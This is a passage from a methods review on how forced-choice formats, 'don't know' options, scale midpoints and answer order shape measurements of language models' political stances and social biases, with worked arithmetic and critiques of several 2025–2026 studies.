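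Such prompts still ask for a side, so researchers have also used ordinary writing requests to see what models do when nobody asks for one. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 3,916 request templates ("write a blog about ...") and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of 1,000 templates and sorted each reply into one of six classes: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or refusal.

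When the request named an issue without suggesting a side, every model gave the same kind of reply at least half the time on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and its usual reply was for or against on 111 of them and neutral on 69. Only one model refused most of the time on any issue, and it did so on just one. Some of the issues, such as domestic violence, don't call for a balanced essay, but most are contested.

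*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026. The study combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks in Swedish and collected replies from six current models. Only 0.9% of the replies were refusals. When the prompt did not call the proposal good or bad, GPT wrote mainly balanced text on 77 issues, while Grok did so on 9. On 50 issues, more than half of Grok's texts were entirely supportive.

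"Supportive" means in favour of the proposal as worded, whether that proposal is left-wing or right-wing. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals, perhaps partly because of how the prompts were worded. One of the paper's examples of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that writes in favour of the euro is following instructions, so GPT's balanced texts are more remarkable and Grok's supportive ones less so. A second model classified the texts, and the planned check by human readers was not yet complete.

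*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) asked six systems directly and found GPT the least reluctant to take a side, though the preceding results might suggest the opposite. In most of these conversations, the user first revealed a view on abortion, then asked whether it should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7% of its replies, while the other five declined in 76% to 100%. The table compares these results with the Swedish ones.

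| Developer | Swedish issues with mainly balanced text (of 107) | Swedish issues with mainly one-sided supportive text (of 107) | Replies that took no position on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77 | 2 | 7% |
| Google | 43 | 27 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 31 | 21 | 92% |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 78% |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 76% |
| xAI (Grok) | 9 | 50 | 85% |

The two studies used different models from most of these developers, and abortion is a single topic, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But both studies tested Grok 4.3, and its behavior differed greatly between them. It readily wrote a one-sided text on request but seldom stated a view of its own on abortion. The users' disclosures don't explain this, because in conversations without any, GPT declined 2% of the time and the other five at least 98%. Reports of how often a model takes a side therefore need to name the task as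 well as the model.

Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if it laid out both sides without endorsing either, while Bruinsma and colleagues classed such a text as neutral. Under Timoneda's definition, the 0.9% refusal rate in the Swedish study would have been many times higher. Pressing for an answer, a mild form of force, had no effect on Google's Gemma, which declined in all 900 of its replies about abortion. Systems that decline on abortion can still take sides on other topics. Claude and Grok declined only 1% of the time when users asked about pineapple on pizza.

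### Measuring without force first

To judge how informative a forced answer is, a researcher should first give the model the question and the list of answers with no instruction to choose, no restriction on decoding and no retries. Several wordings are better than one, and a repeat run in the same format shows how often answers change even when the format doesn't. Röttger and colleagues also recommend tests that match what users are likely to do, so a study of a writing assistant should include writing tasks with no list of answers.

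The researcher then needs to classify every reply, at a minimum separating those that pick a listed answer, take a side in other words, set out both sides, decline, or contain nothing usable. Unusable replies are easy to overlook. Bruinsma and colleagues found in a later audit that 1,952 of their 148,302 replies were blank, 1,720 of them from DeepSeek, although their software had recorded those requests as completed.

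Rules that search for key words are often inadequate for this job. When Wang and colleagues compared methods on replies that people had already labelled, string matching got 55% right. A small model trained on 1,000 labelled examples got 99% right, and training it on only 80 still gave 96%, so the labelling need not take long.

Of Grok's 77 replies on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, 12 leaned in favour, 37 leaned against, 25 were neutral and 3 were refusals. If a researcher discarded the neutral replies and refusals, 76% of the remaining replies would be against the proposal. In the full count, 48% were against it and more than a third took no side. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 76% will expect Grok to oppose the proposal far more often than it does.

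After measuring the unforced baseline, the researcher can increase the pressure to choose one step at a time and count the same classes of reply at each step. An instruction to choose can't account for much of the measured stance of a model that already takes a side in 95% of unforced replies. If the model takes a side in only 2% of them, nearly all of the forced result comes from behaviour that users would rarely see.

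The published report should then state the force applied:

- the exact wording of any instruction to choose, and any sample answer in the prompt
- any restriction on decoding, and which answers the scoring left out
- the number of retries, with refusal rates from the first attempt
- any models or questions that the researcher dropped because of refusals

Excluding models for refusing forces a choice at the level of the whole study. Barmettler also gave 72 models a Swiss voting questionnaire and left out four that refused more than a quarter of the questions. He reports the exclusion, so readers can tell that the tight political cluster he found does not include the models most inclined to decline.

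## Adding and removing options on the same questions

Survey researchers use split ballots, which give each version of a question to a different group, because a person who has answered one version remembers it when answering the other. A language model in a new conversation has no memory of the last one, so researchers can ask the same model both versions hundreds of times in separate conversations and compare its answers.

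### The paired comparison

In a paired comparison, the model, the question, the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings stay the same, and only the list of answers changes. But adding an option can also change the positions of the others. If a researcher puts a midpoint between "agree" and "disagree", "disagree" moves from B to C. If "don't know" goes at the end, "disagree" is no longer the last answer. A model that tends to pick B, or whatever comes last, will then change its answers because of the options' positions, regardless of what the new option means.

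In *Prism-1* (2026), a single shuffle of the options changed 20.0% of the answers from Qwen3-8B and 11.9% of those from Gemma 4 12B. The position of the non-committal option can also affect how often a model chooses it. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) used short stories that didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so "unknown" was correct. Mistral 7B chose "unknown" 83% of the time when it came first in the list, but 52% when it came second, after the woman. Gemma 3 12B chose "unknown" somewhat more often when it came last.

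An average can hide these changes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that a model abstained on 92.6% of items when "unknown" came first and on about 95% when it came second or third. Although these rates differ by less than three percentage points, 7.8% of the items switched between an answer and an abstention when only the positions changed.

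A researcher should therefore hold these things constant:

- the model version, the system prompt and the temperature
- the question and the instruction ("choose one of the listed answers" suits any list, while "choose A or B" does not)
- the number of draws per question, and the rule for invalid replies

Researchers should rotate the order of the answers, their letters and the position of the non-committal option, testing every question with the full set of positions. They can't sensibly shuffle a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", but they can reverse it and move "don't know" from the bottom to the top.

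*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) points out that a midpoint differs from a way not to answer, so it is also best to change one option at a time. A full design uses the same four lists of answer options as the Austrian student experiment.

The comparison then needs two controls. One is a repeat run of each list, which gives the churn floor. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, describe a neat way to subtract it. They run each list twice and calculate, for each question:

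excess = (change between lists)² − (d₁² + d₂²) ÷ 2

Here d₁ is the difference between the two runs of the first list, and d₂ is the same difference for the second. Suppose that "agree" changes by 10 percentage points between lists, while the repeat runs differ by 6 points for the first list and 8 for the second. The excess is 100 − (36 + 64) ÷ 2 = 50, and its square root is about 7 points. This is a rough guess for a single question, so the researcher averages the excess over many questions before taking the root. Squaring keeps increases on some questions from cancelling decreases on others, and the subtraction removes the change expected from random variation alone.

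The other control is a change that leaves the question's meaning intact, such as a typo. People read "sicence" as "science" and answer as before, but a model may react to any change in the prompt's text, and adding an option changes the text as well as the choices. If a misspelling moves a model's answers by ten points, a ten-point change after adding "don't know" is no evidence that the model responded to the option's meaning.

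### Midpoints and "don't know" in the models of 2023

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, ran an early test of this kind on nine models. Three were base versions of Llama 2, trained only to continue text, and three were chat versions of the same models, trained further on human feedback. The others were Solar (another variant of Llama 2) and two versions of GPT-3.5. These models are all long out of date, so the experiment is now useful mostly for its method.

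The researchers took 126 Pew questions that had a midpoint or could be given one. They compared each with a version that had no midpoint, and separately with one that had "don't know" added at the end. They collected 50 valid answers to each version, asking again whenever a reply was unusable. They left out GPT-4 because it gave only about 21 valid answers in 50 tries.

Their two measures of change were:

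- midpoint removal: mild answers without the midpoint − mild answers with it
- opinion floating: midpoint answers without "don't know" − midpoint answers with it

Mild answers are the ones next to the midpoint, such as "somewhat favor" and "somewhat oppose". Both measures are positive if a model's answers change the way people's are expected to. Neutral respondents should move to a mild answer when the midpoint is removed, and respondents with no opinion should move from the midpoint to "don't know" when that option is added.

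The table gives the average changes in percentage points. The last column gives the largest change from any of three harmless edits: replacing random letters, swapping two letters in a word, and scrambling the middle of words. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Midpoint removal | Opinion floating | Largest change from a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.1* | 4.3 | 1.7* |
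| Llama 2 13B | −3.5 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 12.2 | 2.4 | 0.9* |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 20.1 | −1.3* | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 21.3 | −0.2* | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 26.5 | 1.6 | −7.2 |
| Solar | 17.5 | 1.9 | −3.0* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0 | −11.9 | −14.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 2.0* | 0.1* | −7.1* |

Removing the midpoint had large effects on the chat models, but harmless edits moved these models as well. Scrambling is a severe edit for a program that reads text in tokens. However, the two gentler edits also moved the two smaller chat models by 8 to 10 points. Where an edit had a significant effect on both a base model and its chat version, Tjuatja and colleagues found a larger effect on the chat version in 21 of 27 cases. A rise of 20 points after midpoint removal is therefore less impressive in a model that scrambled letters can move by 16. (The typo figures are also the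 same for both experiments, although the two measures count different answers, so at least one of the comparisons is loose.)

The increase in mild answers is partly automatic. When the midpoint is removed, the answers it would have received move to other options, and some will be mild even if the model chooses at random. The measure also combines mild answers from both sides. If 20 midpoint answers all become "somewhat favor", the result is the same as if 10 become "somewhat favor" and 10 become "somewhat oppose", though only the first would change the model's stance.

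Opinion floating was small where it appeared at all. Even a positive result is ambiguous, because "don't know" may draw equally from every option. If it draws a fifth of the answers from each, a midpoint that had 30% drops to 24%, even though "don't know" has no special appeal to those who would choose the midpoint. GPT-3.5 Turbo was unusual in choosing the midpoint more often, by about 12 points, after "don't know" was added. Drawing answers away from the existing options can't produce that increase, so the longer list must have changed how the model chose among them.

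### Missing options in the World Values Survey

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, repeated the idea with newer models and questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. They asked nine models 62 questions, each in 12 versions and 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. One version left out "don't know", which they treat as a refusal option. Others added or removed a midpoint on the scale. Every prompt told the model that it must pick one of the answers, because the models rarely gave a usable label otherwise.

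They counted the questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution as in the original version. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, which presents software for such experiments, give the results for each model:

| Model | "Don't know" removed | Even number of answers, so no midpoint | Random letters replaced | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 60% | 52% | 50% |
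| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 27% | 32% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 55% | 68% | 69% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 81% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 53% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 45% | 48% | 32% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 68% | 55% | 50% | 47% |

In all nine models, removing "don't know" left at least as many questions unchanged as the typos did. Removing the midpoint was about as disruptive as a typo. These figures count a question as changed if even one answer out of 25 differs. They also lack a baseline for how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. The smallest Llama model's answers vary so much that its distribution would probably change on most questions even if the prompt stayed the same.

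Without a "don't know" option, the larger models' distributions hardly moved, while those of Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B shifted weakly toward the center of the scale. Those two models also had the highest rates of "don't know" and invalid answers, often above 30%, compared with typically below 10% for Llama 3.3 70B, Phi and Mistral. A model that seldom answers "don't know" has few answers to redistribute, so its stable distribution doesn't show where such answers would go.

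Adding a midpoint had a clearer effect. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini and Mistral gave answers closer to the center, on average, when the scale had an explicit midpoint. Kreutner and colleagues report that 67% of the models chose the midpoint of a five-point scale significantly more often than chance, and 89% did so on an 11-point scale. If every answer is equally likely, the midpoint is chosen 20% of the time on the five-point scale but only about 9% of the time on the 11-point scale, so the threshold was lower on the longer scale.

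Rupprecht and colleagues also found that all nine models favored the last answer on the list. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when that answer was listed last instead of first. This bias complicates any test that removes a "don't know" from the bottom of the list, because the answer above it becomes last and may be chosen more often for that reason alone.

### Longer scales and yes-or-no questions

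Reducing a scale to two answers also removes its midpoint. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, to judge 210 value statements while playing survey respondents with given backgrounds. The models either rated each statement from 0 (completely oppose) to 10 (completely support) or answered yes or no. The researchers counted ratings above 5 as support and randomly assigned each 5 to support or opposition.

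Support was 74.5% on the graded scale and 60.7% with yes or no. To test whether a preference for the word "no" explained the difference, the researchers replaced the words with digits. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did. The labels made some difference, but every two-option version produced less support than the graded scale. By contrast, in a survey of Honduran households that Lu and colleagues cite, people said "yes" more often when they had only two options.

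Half of the 5s already counted as support, so turning every 5 into a "no" would lower support by half their share. For the lost midpoint to explain the whole 13.8-point drop, 27.6% of all ratings would have to be 5s, and every one would have to become a "no". It seems more likely that some ratings of 6 or 7 also became "no", which would mean that the models don't divide support from opposition at 5. The comparison therefore changes more than whether a neutral answer is available, and it concerns simulated people instead of the models' own stances.

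Merzlyakova and colleagues tested scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points on three small models. On Pew questions about gender, the models' answers matched Americans' answers much less closely on the two-point scale than on the four-point scale, and adding more points made little difference. If this holds more widely, going from two options to four matters more than whether the scale has an exact middle.

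The models also used the middle of the scale less than people tend to. On the stories with too little information, Gemma chose a listed "unknown" 79% of the time, but when it rated its agreement with a statement about one character, only 39% of its answers were in the neutral part of the scale. For Mistral, the figures were 64% and 22%. The two-point scales, which had no neutral part, may have lowered the averages, but not by enough to fully explain these gaps. The task also changed, since a model can reasonably disagree with "the girl is bad at math" because the story doesn't say so.

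Gemma strongly agreed with a stereotype in 24% of these ratings, but its average bias was almost exactly zero because equally strong answers in the other direction cancelled these out. An average in the middle of the scale therefore doesn't prove that the model chose the midpoint, and a paired comparison should report the count of each answer.

### Which way the moved answers lean

With the full counts, a researcher can estimate how the non-committal answers divide when the model has to take a side. Suppose a model answers one question 100 times with "don't know" on the list and 100 times without it:

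| | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" listed | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| "Don't know" not listed | 55 | 45 | – |

When "don't know" is available, 75% of the committed answers agree. Without it, agreement is 55%. At first sight the model still leans toward agreement, only less strongly. But if the 40 committed answers stay as they were, the other 60 must account for the 25 extra "agree" answers and the 35 extra "disagree" answers. They lean the other way. The general formula is:

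share of moved answers that agree = (forced agree − committed agree) ÷ number moved

In the example this is (55 − 30) ÷ 60, or about 42%. If the moved answers had split in the same proportion as the committed ones, 45 of the 60 would have agreed and the forced result would have been 75 to 25. If the model had chosen at random between agreeing and disagreeing, the result would have been 60 to 40 on average.

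The two sets of 100 answers are separate draws, so no individual answer has moved, and the comparison has added sampling error. The 42% has a 95% margin of about 19 points either way, so the true share could be from 22% to 61%. That range excludes the 75% lean of the committed answers but includes an even split. With 1,600 draws per list, the same proportions would give a range of about 37% to 47%, which would also exclude an even split.

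Greedy decoding, which takes only the most probable answer, would be misleading here. It would return "don't know" with the first list and "agree" with the second, so a researcher using it would conclude that the non-committal answers concealed agreement.

When few answers move, the overall balance can look stable, as it did in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, even if the moved answers are random. For example, if 10 answers in 100 are non-committal and 75% of the rest agree, replacing those 10 with coin tosses would lower agreement only from 75% to 72.5%.

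### Do committed answers stay put?

The formula assumes that listing "don't know" only takes some answers away and does not change the rest. Choice theory has a stricter version of this assumption, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which holds that adding an option should not change the odds between the existing ones. Models often violate it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a World Values Survey question on the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without it, the model might give them 75% and 15%, even though the removed option had received hardly any answers. The odds of "very important" against "not very important" would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

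*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six conditions of rational choice. The one that models met least well was that adding an option should not change the odds of choosing one existing option over another. Adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the original two still shifted the odds between those two.

Rajput and colleagues measured the size of such shifts in Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into listed categories. After they subtracted run-to-run variation, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 in log-odds. A shift of 0.20 turns an even split into 55 to 45, and one of 0.52 turns it into 63 to 37. Even a category from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, had an effect at the lower end of this range. The researchers also tested a small general language model by listing all the options in the prompt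 and reading the probabilities directly. Its shifts were larger, roughly 0.7 to 1.1. The texts were bank customers' questions and news stories, so the shifts may differ in size for opinions.

In the worked example, a shift of 0.20 against agreement would turn one or two of the 40 committed answers from "agree" to "disagree", which would put agreement among the moved answers at 44% instead of 42%. A shift of 0.52 would turn about four and put it at 49%, and a shift of 1 would turn about nine and put it at 57%. The claim that the moved answers lean toward disagreement is therefore weak, since a net change of only five committed answers would erase that lean. The claim that they lean less toward agreement than the committed answers do is much stronger, since it would take a net change of 20 to make the two equal.

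Repeated sampling allows a researcher to check the assumption for a particular model and set of questions. The best questions for this are ones where the model almost always takes a side even though "don't know" is available. Suppose that in 100 draws with that option, the model agrees 80 times, disagrees 18 times and says "don't know" twice, and that in 100 draws without it, the model agrees only 65 times. Reassigning the two "don't know" answers can't lower agreement, so, apart from sampling error, at least 15 answers must have switched from agree to disagree. The researcher should pick the questions using one batch of draws and measure the change on another, because the model will have taken a side so often on some questions only by luck.

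Passing this check is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model may be steadier on questions where it nearly always commits than on those where it says "don't know" 60% of the time. Repeating the check at commitment rates of, say, 95%, 80% and 60% helps, though the moved answers make the results harder to interpret at the lower rates. Another check is to add an absurd option that the model never chooses. Any change in the balance beyond the churn floor then comes from the longer list itself, and suggests how far committed answers may shift when the extra option is "don't know".

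Sometimes the problem is visible because the formula gives an impossible result. If agreement falls from 30 with "don't know" listed to 20 without it, the share of moved answers that agree comes out at minus 17%. A share can't be negative, so if the drop is too large to be chance, some committed answers must have changed.

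## Comparing forced answers with the answers a model volunteers

A model that declines most questions when allowed to will usually still answer some, and researchers can compare these voluntary answers with the forced ones. The argument is that if the model has a lean it normally withholds, the same lean should appear in its voluntary answers. Removing the non-committal option would then add more answers of the same kind and hardly change the split between the sides. If the model has no lean on the questions it declines, its forced answers should be arbitrary and pull the split toward even.

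A match between forced and volunteered answers means little for a model that nearly always takes a side, since the two sets of answers are almost identical, but it means more for a model that seldom does. If a model volunteers a side only 20% of the time, and 80% of those answers favor the same side, then 56% of its forced answers would favor that side if it chose between the two sides at random in the remaining cases. But such a model may volunteer too few answers for a fair comparison.

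### Two ways to ask about the same people

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* makes this comparison using tests of social bias. The researchers asked ten open-weight models, with 14 to 120 billion parameters, questions about gender, race and religion, and collected 25 answers to each prompt. The figures below are for the gender questions, with the models told to reason step by step before answering.

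They asked each question in two settings. In the comparative setting, the model reads, for example, that a board meeting started late because a man and a woman were late, and has to say whether the woman or the man was the secretary. In the isolated setting, it answers yes or no to "Was the woman the secretary?" and, in a separate prompt, to the same question about the man. The researchers then calculated a *parity gap*:

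parity gap = average over all questions of (preference for one side − preference for the other)

In the comparative setting, the preference for a side is the share of answers that pick it, averaged over both orders of the options. A split of 88 to 12 gives a gap of 76 points. In the isolated setting, the preference for a group is its "yes" rate divided by the sum of both groups' "yes" rates. If the model says "yes" 20% of the time about the woman and 5% about the man, the preferences are 0.8 and 0.2, and the gap is 60 points. If it never says "yes" about either, the gap is zero.

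The gap differed significantly between the two settings in 47 of 50 combinations of model and test, and it was larger in the comparative setting in 46 of those 47. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose whether a man or a woman should get a benefit such as a kidney transplant, it picked the woman about 89% of the time. When it was asked about each separately, the gap was less than one point.

The researchers conclude that direct comparison brings out latent discrimination. But in the isolated setting, the model can also avoid taking a side by answering both questions the same way. A model that answers "no" to both secretary questions, because the text never identifies the secretary, gets a gap of zero. The two settings therefore differ partly in whether the model is forced to choose, and comparing them doesn't show whether forcing a choice revealed the bias or created it.

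### The bias tests

The secretary question comes from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, written to test language models. In another question, a girl and a boy stay behind after a math class to talk to the teacher. The model has to say who is bad at math or, in a companion question, who is good at it. It can choose the girl, the boy or "unknown", which appears in one of ten wordings, such as "cannot be determined".

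Each question comes with a short text that doesn't settle the answer and a longer one that does. With the short text, "unknown" is always correct. If the short text mentions a boy and a girl, the longer one might add that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing. Each question also has a companion question to detect a simpler habit, such as always naming the girl. A model with that habit gives the stereotyped answer to one question and the opposite answer to the other, so its answers cancel out.

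BBQ's usual score for the short texts depends on how often a model gives an answer other than "unknown" and which way those answers lean. *PakBBQ* (2025), a culturally adapted version, gives the formula as the lean among those answers, from −1 to 1, multiplied by the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that says "unknown" 98 times in 100 and gives the stereotyped answer twice scores only 0.02, although both of its other answers lean the same way.

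*To Compare, or Not to Compare* mainly uses the short texts and, in its basic format, leaves out "unknown", the correct answer. If a model forced to choose picks the woman as the secretary, its answer is a guess, and it would be odd to call it a view the model had withheld.

The other four tests ask different things:

- StereoSet and RedditBias give two sentences, such as one about a schoolboy playing football and one about a schoolboy playing with dolls, and ask which is more odd or unusual.
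- DiscrimEvalGen asks which of two people should receive something desirable, such as the kidney.
- DecodingTrust-Toxicity asks whether a man or a woman is more likely to have written an abusive message.

A model can answer some of these questions from knowledge of what is common in the world. In the kidney question, gender is the only basis for choosing between the two people.

### What happened when models could decline

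The researchers repeated the comparative questions with a third answer, "Prefer not to answer", always listed last. The table shows how often the ten models chose it, given as a range, and the average size of the parity gap, calculated here from each model's published results.

| Test | "Prefer not to answer" chosen | Average gap without it | Average gap with it | Models whose gap moved by 5 points or more |
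|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.4% to 19.6% | 59 | 60 | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | 0.5% to 43.6% | 72 | 76 | 4 of 10 |
| BBQ | 80.5% to 99.7% | 23 | 12 | 9 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 38.4% to 98.0% | 26 | 19 | 6 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | 0.0% to 84.0% | 89 | 94 | 3 of 10 |

The option moved the gap by at least five points in 23 of the 50 combinations. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that it rarely shifted the gap by more than five points and that committed answers therefore closely mirror forced ones.

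Results were most stable on StereoSet, where seven of the ten models declined less than 5% of the time. Llama 4 Scout declined only 0.4% of the time, so those few answers could hardly have changed its gap. On BBQ, every model declined at least 80% of the time, and all nine of the larger changes in the gap were decreases. Qwen3.6-35B's gap fell from 34 points to 5. On DiscrimEvalGen, the gap fell from 77 points to 33 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 50 to 17 for DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B, but rose from 22 to 35 for Llama 4 Scout.

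These figures also omit the direction of the gap, so a model that favored women by four points without the option and men by four points with it would appear unchanged.

### Prompts with no committed answers

Part of the falls on BBQ comes from the scoring, which makes them weaker evidence against a lean that models hold back. According to an appendix, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* drops the neutral answers within each prompt and calculates the preferences from the rest. If every answer is neutral, it sets both preferences to 0.5, so the prompt adds zero to the gap.

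Suppose a test collects 25 answers to each of four prompts. The model gives the stereotyped answer all 25 times on the first prompt, gives it once and declines 24 times on the second, and always declines on the other two. All 26 committed answers are stereotyped, so the gap is 100 points among committed answers and 26 points among all 100 answers. The published method gives a gap of 50 points because it counts the single committed answer on the second prompt as much as the 25 on the first, and counts the two prompts with no committed answers as zero.

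This matters a great deal for a model that nearly always declines. DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B declined 99.5% of the time on BBQ, so only 0.5% of its answers took a side. Even if each of those answers came from a different prompt, they would cover only about 12.5% of prompts (0.5% × 25 answers per prompt). The model's gap when it was allowed to decline therefore could not exceed about 12.5 points, however one-sided those answers were. The published gap is 8.2 points, down from 24.2 when the model was forced to choose.

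On the prompts where this model committed to an answer, the gap must have averaged at least 66 points (8.2 ÷ 12.5). Its committed answers leaned much more strongly than its forced ones, although the published figures seem to show the opposite.

By the same arithmetic, prompts with a committed answer could contribute at most 12.5 of the 24.2 points when the model was forced to choose. The rest must come from prompts the model declined every time, which implies an average gap of at least 13 points on those prompts, or a split of roughly 57 to 43. Random guessing would not be expected to produce that gap, but guessing from a stereotype would, and so would a lean the model didn't express when it could decline.

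The strongest evidence that a model holds back a lean when it declines comes from GPT-OSS-120B on the abusive messages. It declined 48% of the time and almost always named the man when it answered, for a gap of 99.8 points. With a gap that large, almost every prompt must have had at least one committed answer, so the rule for silent prompts made no difference. If the model had chosen at random when forced to give the answers it had declined, it would have named the man about 76% of the time. It named him 92% of the time, so at least 84% of those answers must have named him. Some committed answers may also have changed, but nearly all of them already named the man, so any change would only raise that figure. Here forcing an answer mostly extended a pattern that was already present when the model could decline. That pattern may only be an estimate of who writes abusive messages.

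### A few answers on selected questions

Models don't decline at random, which weakens the match test even where the scoring is sound. The committed answers come from questions where something, such as a strong stereotype or a clue in the wording, led the model to answer.

Suppose a model has a strong lean on ten of 100 questions and none on the other 90. When it may decline, it answers only the ten and takes the same side 95% of the time. When it must answer all 100, it splits evenly on the other 90, and the share for that side falls to 54.5%. A researcher could wrongly conclude that forcing answers had weakened a general lean, when the model leaned on only ten questions. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing forced and voluntary answers question by question, and by reporting separately the forced answers to questions on which the model never takes a side voluntarily.

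The comparison is also harder when a model volunteers few answers. If it commits only five times and takes the same side in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 28% to 99%, so almost any forced result would match it. Pairwise rankings of values raise the same problem. *Mind the Gap* found that the rankings from models' abstract and practical choices stopped agreeing once models could abstain from both.

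The content of a question strongly affects which answers are left to compare. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2025) also asked models to allocate a kidney, but between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Those models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip, while people expressed it much more often. On DiscrimEvalGen, where the two candidates differed only in gender, most models declined more than 80% of the time. A model's committed answers about patients of different ages would therefore be a poor guide to what it would do with two patients who differed only in gender.

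A volunteered answer can still change with the wording of the question. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models direct questions on 24 political issues, using three wordings for each. The models took a side in almost every case, though many of the questions encouraged this by asking which side was justified. All nine supported equal rights for women under every wording. On Kashmir, eight favored India by majority vote, but seven of those eight gave the opposite answer to at least one wording.

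When Alali and colleagues also added arguments, reversed the question or changed its language, the model's stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 model-issue combinations. Mistral 7B changed its stance on 19 issues and Grok-3-mini on five. Even if a forced answer matched the one Mistral volunteered, a different prompt would often have changed the volunteered answer.

### Swapping the order of the answers

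To find out whether a model prefers what an answer says or where it stands, a researcher asks the question twice with the options in opposite orders. A model that prefers the content has to change its letter to keep the same choice. A model that prefers the position keeps its letter and so changes its choice. These are some possible results for a choice between a woman and a man:

| Woman chosen when listed first | Woman chosen when listed second | Average | Interpretation |
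|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Steady choice of the woman |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | Always picks the first answer |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No preference for either person or position |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | A lean toward the woman and toward the first answer |

A model that always picks the first answer has the same average across the two answer orders as one that is evenly divided. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, with no rule that settled the choice, and collected 20 single-letter answers in each order. On one dilemma Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so averaging the two orders made it look evenly divided.

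To catch this, Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the most common letter is the same in both orders. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would be locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance, so only a clearly higher rate is evidence of a position habit. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas through the command-line program that subscribers use, 39% with direct access to the model, and 22% with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on 100% through a client that left it little room to reason and 22% in a setup that allowed reasoning.

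DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 between those two setups, on a scale where 0 means evenly split on every dilemma and 1 means the same choice every time. An auditor who saw only the lower score would have called DeepSeek neutral.

Opus refused 74 of 720 forced choices through direct access and none through the subscribers' program. In a separate run, adding a system prompt like those developers give AI agents removed all of its refusals.

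This offers another explanation for a result in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*. Models' comparative gaps shrank when they had to answer at once instead of reasoning first. GPT-OSS-120B's gap fell from 65 points to about zero on StereoSet and from 77 to about zero on RedditBias. The researchers conclude that reasoning strengthens bias. But the gap averages the two orders of the options, so a model that picks the same letter in both orders also gets a gap of zero. Without the results for each order, we can't tell whether reasoning created the lean or let the model attend to the content of the options.

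Yes-or-no questions need the same treatment. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) attributes this bias in moral judgments to the answer format, not to a change of judgment.

### Answers that models call random

When forced to choose, some models write that they will choose at random. If they did, they would choose the same person or sentence about half the time after the order of the options was swapped. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* measures how often this happened in pairs of replies that both contained a phrase such as "coin flip", "guess" or "not sure". A rate of 100% means that the model always chose the same person or sentence after the swap, and 0% means that it always chose the same letter. The rate was above 55% in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and test, and below 45% in the other five.

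An agreement rate of 70% implies quite a strong lean. If a model picks one side with probability *q* in either order, its two choices agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 70% when *q* is about 82%. But the lean can favor different sides on different questions, so a high rate doesn't show a consistent stereotype.

The list of phrases also includes "ambiguous", "unknown" and "either", which can appear in answers that don't claim to be random, such as "the text is ambiguous, but the man seems more likely". The researchers acknowledge that keyword matching is brittle, and they ran a second test in which the prompt told the model to give a random answer.

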